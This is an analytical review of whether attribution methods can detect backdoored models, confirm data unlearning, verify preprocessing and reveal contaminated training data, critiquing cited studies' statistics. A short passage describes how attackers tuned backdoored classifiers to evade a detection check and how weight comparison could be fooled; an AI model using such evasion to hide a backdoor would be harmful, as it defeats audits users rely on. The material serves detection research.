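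In the main experiments, eight honest and eight malicious servers each received a model halfway through its training and continued for about five epochs (passes through the training data). The model was either a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 or a VGG-11 trained on photographs of traffic signs. The honest servers' models were retrained controls, with the same data and starting point but different random seeds. For CIFAR-10, the distances for all 28 pairs of honest models fell into a single bar of the histogram, while the distances for the other 92 pairs, which included at least one backdoored model, were spread over a wide range.

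The client doesn't know which servers are honest, but assumes that at least half of them are and that the malicious servers don't collude or use identical backdoors. The client sorts the 120 distances and finds the 28 consecutive distances with the smallest variance, which should be those between pairs of honest servers. Each honest server's distances to the seven other honest servers should be similar to these. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

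Across 15 runs with varying datasets and settings, this procedure classified 239 of 240 servers correctly. The only error was flagging an honest server. The 240 classifications are not independent, since the 16 servers in each run share a starting model and every classification uses the same cluster of distances. The 28 honest distances are not independent either, because they all come from eight models, so the p-values shouldn't be taken literally. Even so, one error in 15 runs is strong evidence that the models differed by more than ordinary retraining variation.

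In some runs, the starting model already contained a backdoor, and the honest servers still passed. The distances therefore reflect only differences that arose after the models began training separately. If two companies build on the same backdoored model, comparing their products won't reveal the backdoor.

Malicious servers could change the training procedure as well as the images, and some of the attacks require this, so a large distance shows only that a server departed from the instructions in some way. It also doesn't show how effective the backdoor is. For one family of attacks, Jia and colleagues found no strong correlation between the distance from clean models and how often the trigger worked.

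This works best when honest models vary little. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) from 0.01 to 0.1, the honest models varied so much that the client could no longer identify their cluster. The honest models were also more spread out early in training, when the test misjudged one of 32 models. The honest distances were still distinct after about ten epochs of separate training instead of five. Two finished models usually don't share a recent starting point, as the models in these experiments did, so retraining variation is likely to be a much bigger obstacle for an investigator comparing them.

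The method also needed about six honest servers to stay above 95% accuracy, whatever the total number of servers. In a small experiment with text, two malicious and three honest servers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify news articles. The method identified all five correctly, but a single group of five is weak evidence that it works as well for text as for images.

### Are explanations better than predictions here?

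Jia and colleagues could also separate the honest models from the backdoored ones without attributions. The honest models formed a separate cluster when compared by their raw output scores on clean test images, by their weights, or by the activations of a hidden layer. Jia and colleagues still prefer Zest, mainly because they think it is harder to deceive. An attacker who wants a backdoored model to pass as honest would have to imitate an honest model on the masked copies as well as on the original images.

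In tests, attackers who knew the method trained an honest model themselves and then adjusted the backdoored one to give the same outputs on masked images. This reduced the distances, but even the best of five attempts in each setting didn't bring them into the range of honest models. Knowing exactly which reference images the client would use helped the attackers only a little. Comparing weights was easier to defeat, because an attacker could lower the learning rate to keep the backdoored model close to its starting point.

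Jia and colleagues did not run the same attack against a comparison of output scores. They argue that such a comparison would be easier to fool because it covers fewer inputs. That seems plausible if both methods use the same 128 images. But a client who can make 128,000 queries for Zest could compare the output scores on all the masked copies directly, without fitting linear models. An attacker would then have just as many outputs to imitate.

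### Checking that data were removed

Unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their records. The exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, which takes less compute but makes it harder to know whether the influence is gone.

Song and colleagues tested ModelGiF on this problem using Jia et al.'s set-up for Zest. They chose 128 random training images for deletion and measured how far three other classifiers were from the original, using those 128 images as the reference inputs.

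| Classifier | Starting point | Training data | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | New random weights | All images | Baseline |
| Exactly unlearned | New random weights | All but the 128 images | Above the baseline |
| Approximately unlearned | The original's weights | All images, then training to forget the 128 | Far below the baseline, but rising as unlearning continues |

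The unrelated classifier is a retrained control. Neither it nor the exactly unlearned classifier inherited anything from the original, so the only systematic difference between them is whether their training data included the deleted images. Comparing them therefore gives the most direct evidence here that gradient-based attributions can reflect training data, as distinct from descent or function. The effect is surprisingly easy to see, given that the 128 deleted images are only about 0.26% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

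Using the deleted images as the reference inputs probably helped a lot. Neural networks can partly memorise their training images, so two models trained on an image may process it more like each other than like a model that wasn't. The difference would presumably be smaller on other images. An investigator would therefore need to have the records in question and couldn't use this test to discover which records a developer had deleted.

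Song and colleagues describe only one classifier of each kind for each dataset, using ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100. If the deleted images made no difference, the exactly unlearned classifier would still be further from the original than the unrelated one about half the time on each dataset, and about a quarter of the time on both. The experiment would be much more convincing with several retrained classifiers of each kind, which would show how much the baseline varies.

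The approximately unlearned classifier is close to the original, and Song and colleagues infer from this that approximate methods don't delete data thoroughly. They may well be right, but the approximately unlearned classifier started with the original's weights, so it would probably resemble the original even if the influence of the 128 images had vanished completely. One way to separate the two explanations is to train a model without the 128 images, apply the same unlearning procedure to it, and measure how far it moves. If it stays about as close to its starting point as the unlearned classifier did to the original, closeness isn't a sign of leftover influence.

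The same problem affects the finding that distance rises as unlearning continues, which Song and colleagues interpret as gradual forgetting. Almost any further training moves a model away from where it began. If a regulator accepted a large distance as proof of deletion, a developer might pass by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data.

Kasrelou (2025), a thesis at Polytechnique Montréal, offers a shift in LIME importance scores across features as another kind of evidence for successful unlearning. The shift shows that the model changed, but again it needs a comparison with models that received a similar amount of further training without unlearning. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether the model forgot the chosen records or changed only because it was trained further.

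It might be better to compare the unlearned model with newly trained models than with the original. An investigator could train five models with the disputed records and five without, all from new random weights, and check which group's attributions for those records are more like the unlearned model's. None of the ten models would descend from the original, so inherited weights would no longer make the unlearned model look closer to one group than it is. However, this check would require ten training runs, and developers use approximate unlearning to avoid retraining a model even once.

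## Can attributions show how the training data were prepared?

Skipping a cleaning step leaves the training records roughly the same, so it may change the model much less than using a different dataset would. Li, Halimi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Verification of ML Preprocessing via Model Behavior Indicators*, tried to detect skipped steps from a model's predictions and its LIME or SHAP scores. Their paper is the peer-reviewed version of a preprint, *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning*, and the two versions give very different accuracies for what seems to be the same task.

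### How the verifier checks a pipeline

A researcher has trained a model on sensitive records, such as health data, and claims to have prepared them properly. The preprint describes a way for a verifier to check this claim without seeing the records.

1. The researcher adds random noise to the raw dataset and gives the verifier the noised copy. The researcher also names the type of model, such as logistic regression, but keeps its weights secret.
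2. The verifier runs the complete pipeline on the noised copy and trains a shadow model on the result, then does the same for each incomplete pipeline.
3. The verifier queries the researcher's model and all the shadow models on 500 test rows. For each row, a model returns its predicted label and an explanation. With LIME, the explanation consists of the local linear model's coefficients and intercept.
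4. The verifier trains a discriminator on the shadow models' responses, labelled by pipeline. A simpler alternative is to measure cosine distances from the correctly prepared shadow model and use the average distance as a threshold.
5. The verifier applies the discriminator or the threshold to the responses of the researcher's model.

A researcher can provide local differential privacy by adding noise to each record before releasing it. A noised value may be at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely under one original value as under another, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. For a feature with range $s$, the researcher draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $s/\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s/\varepsilon$. If the feature runs from 0 to 100, the standard deviation is 1.4 at ε = 100, 14 at ε = 10 and 1,414 at ε = 0.1. The researcher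 then forces the noised values back into the original range. If the researcher does this by clipping, a value of 80 at ε = 0.1 becomes 100 about 49% of the time and 0 about 46% of the time, so very little of the original information survives.

Li and colleagues assume that the researcher is honest but may make mistakes. The check depends on this assumption because a dishonest researcher could share a noised version of a dataset that was never used to train the model. In the preprint, the researcher's side also supplies the explanations, which could come from another model. The verifier could compute LIME scores independently, but this would take 2.5 million queries for the 500 rows, with 5,000 altered copies per row.

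Even with an honest researcher, the shadow models don't perfectly match the target. The researcher trains on clean data and the verifier on noised data, so their models can differ even if they use the same pipeline.

### What the preprint found

Li and colleagues trained logistic regressions, decision trees and random forests on three tabular datasets, and repeated each experiment five times. Diabetes has 253,680 survey responses with 21 features, Adult has 48,842 census records with 14 features, and Student Record has 4,424 students with 36 features.

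Every pipeline drops rows with missing values and converts categories to numbers. The complete pipeline then has four optional steps:

- removing duplicate rows
- removing outliers, meaning rows with a value more than three standard deviations from the feature's mean
- scaling each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1
- resampling, which adds examples of the rarer class to balance the classes.

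The 14 incomplete pipelines each leave out one, two or three of these steps. Li and colleagues did not include a pipeline that leaves out all four, although a researcher in a hurry might well skip them all.

The verifier had either to decide whether the pipeline was complete or to identify it among all 15. The preprint gives these approximate accuracies for LIME and logistic regression:

| Task | Method | Strongest noise (ε = 0.1) | Least noise |
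|---|---|---|---|
| Complete or incomplete | Discriminator | Generally above 0.5 | Mostly above 0.8 |
| Complete or incomplete | Distance threshold | Above 0.5 on most datasets | Up to 0.9 |
| Which of 15 pipelines | Discriminator | Below 0.2 | 0.6 on Diabetes, 0.5 on Adult, lower on Student Record |
| Which of 15 pipelines | Distance threshold | Below 0.2 | Almost 1.0 on Diabetes, above 0.8 on Adult |

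SHAP gave similar results, and trees and forests followed the same pattern. Random guessing among 15 pipelines would be right 6.7% of the time, so an accuracy of 60% is about nine times chance.

Li and colleagues conclude in the preprint that the discriminator and the threshold performed similarly on the 15-way task, particularly with little noise. Their figures don't support this, because the threshold was ahead by about 0.4 on Diabetes and at least 0.3 on Adult with the least noise. The conclusion may hold at intermediate noise levels, since they also describe the methods as comparable at the highest ε that keeps the success rate of an attack on the records' privacy below 0.5.

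The threshold probably leads because it can find an exact match. With no noise (ε = ∞), one of the shadow models has the same training data and pipeline as the researcher's model. Logistic regression with a given penalty has a single solution, and Li and colleagues fixed the random seeds where they could, so the two models should be practically identical. The verifier can identify the pipeline just by finding the shadow model with the same distance. A discriminator that judges one explanation at a time can't make this comparison and also has to handle the differences between rows.

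However, a verifier who has the data without noise doesn't need attributions. They can retrain the logistic regression with each of the 15 pipelines and see which one reproduces the researcher's predictions. The threshold therefore gives its best results when there is no privacy left to protect and a simpler check would be enough.

It is also odd that the threshold worked better for identifying the pipeline than for checking whether it was complete, since identifying the pipeline is enough to tell whether it is complete. This is probably because the verifier uses the average distance as the threshold, so an incomplete pipeline passes if it changes the model less than average.

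### Which omissions were easy to detect?

Skipped resampling was relatively easy to detect, but a failure to remove duplicates was hard to detect. The reviewed version also lists skipped outlier removal among the omissions that were easier to detect.

In the Diabetes data, 13.9% of people have diabetes. Balancing the classes multiplies the odds of diabetes by $0.861/0.139 \approx 6.2$. In a logistic regression, this mostly changes the intercept and barely changes the weights. A person whose predicted risk was 13.9% would now get about 50%. Their LIME scores for the predicted probability would roughly double, because the slope of the logistic curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which rises from 0.12 to 0.25. The model would also label many more people as diabetic, so the verifier might notice the difference from the predictions alone.

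Removing duplicates is hard to detect because it does nothing if the dataset has none, and a few extra copies among 200,000 rows hardly affect the weights. The privacy noise makes it even harder. Each copy of a record gets its own noise, so the copies usually stop being identical, and the verifier finds few of the original duplicates to remove. The verifier then can't use the shadow models to learn what removing them would have done.

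Li and colleagues found no clear relationship between the verifier's accuracy and the Euclidean distance between the differently prepared datasets, so omissions that change the dataset more were not clearly easier to detect.

### Is 0.9 a good score?

If the verifier sees each of the 15 pipelines equally often, 14 out of 15 models are incomplete, so a verifier who always answers "incomplete" is right 93% of the time without looking at any explanations. Li and colleagues give the random baseline as 0.5, which would be appropriate for a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete cases. They don't report in either version how many of each they used.

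The preprint's results suggest that its classes may have been balanced. A discriminator trained on a 14-to-1 split would tend to guess "incomplete" when noise hid the signal, so its accuracy would stay near 0.93, but the actual accuracy fell to around 0.5. This isn't conclusive, because a discriminator trained on noised shadow models could also be systematically wrong about a target trained on clean data.

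The reviewed version looks more worrying. The threshold's accuracy was generally above 0.90 even at ε = 0.1, and was above 0.92 for Adult and Student Record and above 0.95 for Diabetes. A verifier who called almost everything incomplete would get similar accuracy at every noise level.

Li and colleagues also report an F1 score of at least 0.75 at ε = 0.1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of incomplete pipelines that raise an alarm. Always answering "incomplete" gives an F1 of 0.97 with a 14-to-1 split and 0.67 with balanced classes, so 0.75 is either worse than a constant answer or only slightly better. If "complete" counts as the positive class, the constant answer scores zero. Reporting the share of complete pipelines that pass and the share of incomplete ones that fail would show whether the test does better than a constant answer.

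### Scaling changes the inputs as well as the model

In the preprint, Li and colleagues scaled the test rows whenever they had scaled the training data. This is the right way to get sensible predictions, because the inputs must be in the units the model was trained on. But the verifier then explains scaled and unscaled models on different inputs, and the attributions may differ for that reason alone. In a real audit, the verifier would also need to know whether the researcher's model was trained on scaled data, which is part of what the audit is supposed to find out.

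Decision trees show the problem most clearly. A tree splits the data with rules such as "income above 45", and scaling changes the number in the rule but not which people satisfy it. If resampling just copies examples of the rarer class, the 15 pipelines produce only eight different trees. A verifier who relied on the trees' behaviour could then name the right pipeline at most 8 times in 15 on average, or 53%. Yet in the reviewed version, the 15-way accuracy was about 0.8, and switching between model types and explainers typically changed it by only 0.05 to 0.08. Part of that accuracy may come from the scaled inputs. It could also come from resampling, if Li and colleagues created synthetic examples from neighbouring records, since scaling affects which records are neighbours.

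Scaling affects some explainers' scores more than others. For the lending model, the SHAP value for income is 6 with or without scaling. A version of LIME that returned slopes per unit would give 0.4 for income in thousands and 8 for income divided by its standard deviation of 20. A discriminator could separate these LIME scores perfectly, even though the two models make identical predictions. By default, LIME sorts numeric features in tabular data into quartiles, which should remove most of this effect.

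Other experiments confirm that the form of the input can change attributions a lot. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a case in which grouping ages into 12 intervals reduced the SHAP weight of age from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first to fifth place, with the model and explainer unchanged. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, also found that grouping ages changed SHAP scores more than explainer noise did.

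Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, examined the effect of feature scaling. They trained logistic regressions on 20 datasets and compared each explainer's ranking of the features with the ranking by weight times input value. LIME's average rank correlation was 0.497 when they standardised the features and 0.15 when they used min-max scaling. SHAP's stayed at about 0.40, and the models' predictive performance hardly changed. Part of LIME's drop may come from the reference ranking, because weight times value depends on where a scaling method puts zero.

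An easy remedy is to treat the scaling step as part of the model. Every model would then accept the same raw rows, and the verifier could explain them all in the same units.

### No retrained controls

Li and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, but they don't report how much the explanations of correctly prepared models vary between training runs, or how often the verifier flags such models by mistake. For logistic regression on identical data, the variation between runs should be close to zero apart from random choices in resampling. For random forests, and for any shadow model trained on a fresh draw of privacy noise, it could easily be larger than the effect of removing a few duplicates.

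The accuracies also raise doubts about what the verifier was tested on. In one experiment without noise, Li and colleagues changed the order of the four steps and obtained six accuracies for the 15-way task, from 44.87% to 53.20%. If they had counted models, five repeats of 15 pipelines would give 75 models, and every accuracy would be a multiple of 1/75, or about 1.33 percentage points. Five of the six aren't, but all six are multiples of 1/1,500, up to rounding, as they would be if the verifier had been tested on a random fifth of the 7,500 explanations (500 for each of 15 models).

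If this inference from the arithmetic is correct, the training and test sets both contained explanations from the same 15 models, so the discriminator may have learnt to recognise the models instead of their pipelines.

A better test would take little computing time. The verifier could train ten models per pipeline, each with a new seed and on a different random half of the data, and set aside all the explanations from some models for testing. Li and colleagues needed about 11 minutes to train 15 shadow models on the Diabetes data and compute their explanations, so ten such sets would take less than two hours.

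### What changed in the reviewed version

The reviewed version combines the explanations with two other measurements. One is called accuracy shift, though it doesn't need true labels, because it uses the rate at which two models' predicted labels agree. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' output distributions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

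which is zero if the distributions are identical. If one model gives a person a 14% risk of diabetes and another gives 50%, the divergence is 0.29. The verifier now also adds noise to its own test rows before sending them to the researcher's model, to protect the people in them.

The accuracies for the 15-way task with LIME and logistic regression changed considerably:

| Method and dataset | Noise | Preprint | Reviewed version |
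|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, Diabetes | ε = 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Discriminator, Diabetes | Least | About 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Discriminator, Adult | Least | About 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Threshold, Diabetes | ε = 0.1 | Below 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Threshold, Diabetes | Least | Almost 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Threshold, Adult | Least | Above 0.8 | 0.72 |

The discriminator now beats the threshold, and both seem to work well even with very strong noise. The extra measurements might explain some of the discriminator's improvement, but it is hard to see why they would make the threshold perform worse when there is no noise.

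The accuracy of 0.70 at ε = 0.1 is difficult to believe. With that much noise, copies of a record no longer match, and the noise largely determines which rows count as outliers. The verifier therefore can't learn from the shadow models what removing the real duplicates or outliers does. It can tell pipelines apart only by their scaling and resampling, which divide the 15 pipelines into four groups. A verifier that always identified the right group would have to guess within it, and would name the correct pipeline 4 times in 15 on average, or 27%.

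Li and colleagues also report a much lower result themselves. They measured how well the discriminator does on the Diabetes data when they remove one type of information at a time. The values are F1 scores for the 15-way task with LIME and logistic regression:

| Information used | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three measurements | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.365 | 0.586 | 0.762 |
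| Without explanations | 0.489 | 0.304 | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.393 |
| Without output divergence | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.249 | 0.495 | 0.649 |
| Without accuracy shift | 0.246 | 0.304 | 0.365 | 0.572 | 0.717 |

At ε = 1, the full discriminator scores only 0.262, although there is a tenth as much noise as at ε = 0.1. For the Diabetes data without noise, the reviewed version contains an accuracy of 0.85, an F1 of 0.762 and, in the experiment on the order of steps, an accuracy of 53.2%. Different metrics or set-ups may explain part of the gap, but a reader can't tell which figure to expect in practice. If the test used separate models, even 53.2% would be eight times the accuracy expected by chance.

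Without noise, removing the explanations lowers F1 from 0.762 to 0.393, by far the largest drop. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations carry the strongest signal. But including explanations no longer helps at ε = 100, where the noise has a standard deviation of only 1.4% of each feature's range. At ε = 1, removing them nearly doubles F1. This contradicts the claim by Li and colleagues that combining all three measurements makes the verifier degrade gracefully as noise increases.

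Explanations therefore helped only at ε = 1,000 and above, where the noise gives little protection. Even at ε = 100, an attacker who wrongly flags 5% of outsiders could recognise up to half of the people in the Diabetes and Adult training data.

The scores without explanations are oddly higher at ε = 1 than with no noise, although noise should only make the task harder. Li and colleagues give no measure of spread for these scores, so the 0.489 could be due to chance or a mistake. They also compare the explanations with two summary numbers instead of the models' full outputs on the 500 rows, which might have done as well as the explanations.

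### A test with separate datasets

*Privacy-preserving verification of preprocessing in federated learning for genomic data* (Li, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to hospitals or research centres that want to train a model together without sharing patients' genomes. Each site sends a server a noised sample of its genetic data and a LIME vector from a random forest trained on that sample. The server pools the samples, trains a shadow model for each of 15 pipelines and tries to infer which pipeline each site used. The sites and the server both train on noised data, which removes one of the mismatches in the earlier experiments.

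When the verifier had all the data in one place, it identified the pipeline 80% of the time at ε = 3. The researchers then divided the data among three sites and asked only whether all the sites had used the same pipeline. They ran ten trials for each of four numbers of genetic variants:

| Genetic variants | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 4 of 10 |
| 200 | 5 of 10 |
| 500 | 7 of 10 |

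Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy improves with more variants and recommend using at least 200 to 500. However, tossing a coin would give seven or more right answers out of ten about 17% of the time. Over all four settings, the verifier was right in 20 of 40 trials, the average result of tossing a coin.

They attribute the drop to smaller samples and the combined noise from several sites. Differences between the sites' patients could matter just as much. Each site computes its LIME vector on its own prepared data, so the vectors differ in their reference inputs as well as in the models. The server has only one shadow model per pipeline, trained on the pooled data, so it can't measure how much LIME vectors vary between sites that prepared their data in the same way.

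## Can attributions reveal contaminated training data?

Unlike a verifier checking for skipped preparation steps, a verifier checking for contaminated training data often has no list of things to consider. Suppose most of the severe arthritis cases in a set of knee X-rays came from one hospital, which prints a tag on its images. A model trained on them may learn to detect the tag instead of the arthritis. An investigator who doesn't know about the tag would have to notice from the attributions that something is wrong.

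Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attributions can reveal contaminated training data and concluded that they mostly can't. Later that year, Cardozo and colleagues replied that the attributions do contain the information, even if people often can't see it. Tests from 2025 and 2026 support parts of both claims.

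### Planting a signal on purpose

Adebayo and colleagues contaminated three image datasets by adding a spurious signal to the images of one class only. The datasets were hand X-rays sorted by stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signal was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

Training on such data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on the signal, so they measured this with a spurious score. They took images without the signal $c$ that the model $f$ did not assign to the contaminated class $j$, added the signal, and counted how many switched to that class:

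$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

If the tag moves 90 out of 100 hand X-rays into the "before puberty" class, the score is 0.90. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as contaminated, and those scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as clean. The experiments therefore compare two extremes, and a model that relies only partly on the tag could be harder to recognise.

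They tested four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back through the network. Each method produces a heatmap of the image. They compared the heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

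| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Contaminated model on an image with the signal, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal | The method finds a known signal |
| Cause for concern | Contaminated and clean models on an image without the signal | An investigator would see nothing unusual |
| False alarm | Contaminated and clean models on an image with the signal | The clean model looks contaminated |
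| False alarm against the ideal | Clean model on an image with the signal, and the ideal heatmap | The clean model seems to rely on the signal |

### Visible tags and blurred backgrounds

For the hospital tag, the most informative comparison is how closely the contaminated and the clean models' heatmaps match the ideal one. The first number in each cell is for the contaminated models and the second is for the clean models, averaged over five training runs:

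| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag for both contaminated and clean models. For dog breeds, plain gradients even matched the ideal better for the clean model than for the contaminated one. Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes.

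For background blur, the contaminated models' heatmaps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 for similarity to the ideal, so the methods failed even when the researchers knew what to look for. This result is less certain because another appendix table gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same measure on the hand X-rays, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. On these images, the heatmaps of contaminated and clean models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods, and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't alert the investigator to the contamination in this case. But 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity on their own scale, so for those three methods the heatmaps of contaminated and clean models looked rather different.

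Some or all of this difference may be due to variation between training runs. The five runs would have allowed a comparison between clean models, but the tables don't include one.

### Why false alarms weaken the inference

If clean models highlight a tag nearly as often as contaminated ones, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the highlight is hardly evidence of contamination. In that case, an investigator who sees the highlight can't safely infer that the model relies on the tag, or that the tag was correlated with one class in the training data.

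Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied this problem with a better control group. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs, with 25 networks per version:

- confounded, with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
- balanced, with the watermark on half of each
- no watermark.

The balanced networks were trained on images with the watermark but can't use it to predict the class. The confounded networks did use it, as shown by the fall in their AUC (here, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat) from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with the class.

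All five attribution methods tested gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the training data were confounded or balanced. The watermark scored highest in the networks trained without watermarks, so an investigator who ranked the networks by this score would suspect the wrong ones.

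The 2% to 3% probably understates what an investigator could learn. It seems to be a share of all the variation, including the large part that comes from mixing test images with and without the watermark. An investigator can put the watermark on every test image, and the training data would then explain roughly 5% to 10% of the remaining variation. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold on a single heatmap's score would correctly separate confounded from balanced training about 60% of the time.

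Clark and colleagues think the main cause is that watermarks are visually striking. Many of the heatmaps resembled the output of an edge filter, which doesn't use the model at all. Pixel values also matter, because Integrated Gradients multiplies the network's response by the pixel's distance from a baseline, which is usually black. A bright pixel can therefore get a high score even if the network responds to it only weakly. When the researchers inverted the colour scale so that dark pixels had higher values, some methods gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark.

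An explainer can cause a false alarm about the training data even when it describes the model correctly. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an emotion classifier trained on recordings with planted coughs. The attributions located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. But they also gave a cough some importance for a classifier trained on the original recordings, probably because its training data contained very few coughs. If the cough does affect this classifier's output, the attribution is right about the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that coughs went with a particular emotion in the training data.

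Even if a model did learn to rely on a feature, the attribution doesn't show whether the feature is spurious. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right the same way they highlighted cloudy areas of the lung. Someone who knows about X-rays has to recognise that only the cloudy areas are a sign of disease.

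### Can people spot an unknown signal?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. The median ratings were:

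| Information shown | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Contaminated model, uninformed | Contaminated model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on something the user chooses to test, such as a tag. Only informed participants who had concept scores rejected the contaminated model.

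Heatmaps lowered the median rating for the contaminated model from 4 to 3. Adebayo and colleagues report that the result for the uninformed group was statistically significant, so the heatmaps may have made people more doubtful of the model. But a median of 3 is neutral, and an unsure reviewer could easily approve the model.

A better display might help. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports user studies of five tools, including LIME and SHAP, in which visualisations that were easier to understand led people to perceive more bias, though not necessarily to judge it correctly. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the scores of many images by named segments, such as rock or water. A person could then notice that a classifier recognises climbing mostly by the rock, even if they hadn't suspected it. The importance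 of such segments generally fell in a less biased model. This approach needs a segment that corresponds to the signal, so it probably wouldn't reveal a blurred background.

Some contaminated models also produce odd heatmaps for ordinary images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier trained on photographs in which every car had a small white marker in the top-left corner. On unmarked test images, the heatmap still peaked in that corner 56% of the time with a gradient method and 92% of the time with Grad-CAM, which scores regions by the activity of a late layer of the network. Repeated peaks in an empty corner might well make someone suspicious. However, the demonstration is small, and its signal always appears in the same place.

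### Replacing the person with a discriminator

Cardozo and colleagues trained a discriminator to decide from a single explanation whether the model being explained had been trained on contaminated data. The models classified computer-generated shapes from two datasets, dSprites and 3dshapes. The contamination was a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise over the whole image. For each type of contamination, they trained the discriminator on explanations from 140 models and tested it on explanations from other models.

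They wanted a score that would be comparable across different types of explanation, and they derived one from the discriminator's loss. For each explanation $x$, the discriminator $f$ gives a probability to each label $Y$, "contaminated" or "clean". The loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label. If both labels are equally common,

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) + E_x\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Y|x \,\|\, f(x))\bigr],$$

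where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of explanations from contaminated and clean models. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ compares each of them with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

Without an explanation, the discriminator's best option is to give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. The explanation reduces this loss by the amount of information it carries about the label, which is $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$. The last term in the loss is a penalty for giving the wrong probabilities. If this penalty is close to zero, one minus the loss estimates $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$.

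Suppose a heatmap highlights the top-left corner for 90% of contaminated models and 10% of clean ones. The best discriminator assigns a 90% probability of contamination when the corner is highlighted and 10% when it isn't. Its loss is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

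In practice, the penalty was often too large to ignore. A discriminator that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 loses 10 bits on that explanation, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Cardozo and colleagues therefore report accuracy instead, where chance is 50%. Accuracy still gives a lower bound on the divergence. For example, 80% accuracy implies at least 0.28 bits.

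| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients heatmap | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training examples | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

The 3dshapes heatmaps identified contaminated models at least 98% of the time, even for images that did not contain the signal and came from other classes. People can't see any obvious sign of contamination in these heatmaps. For the same kind of image in dSprites, accuracy was 59% to 69%.

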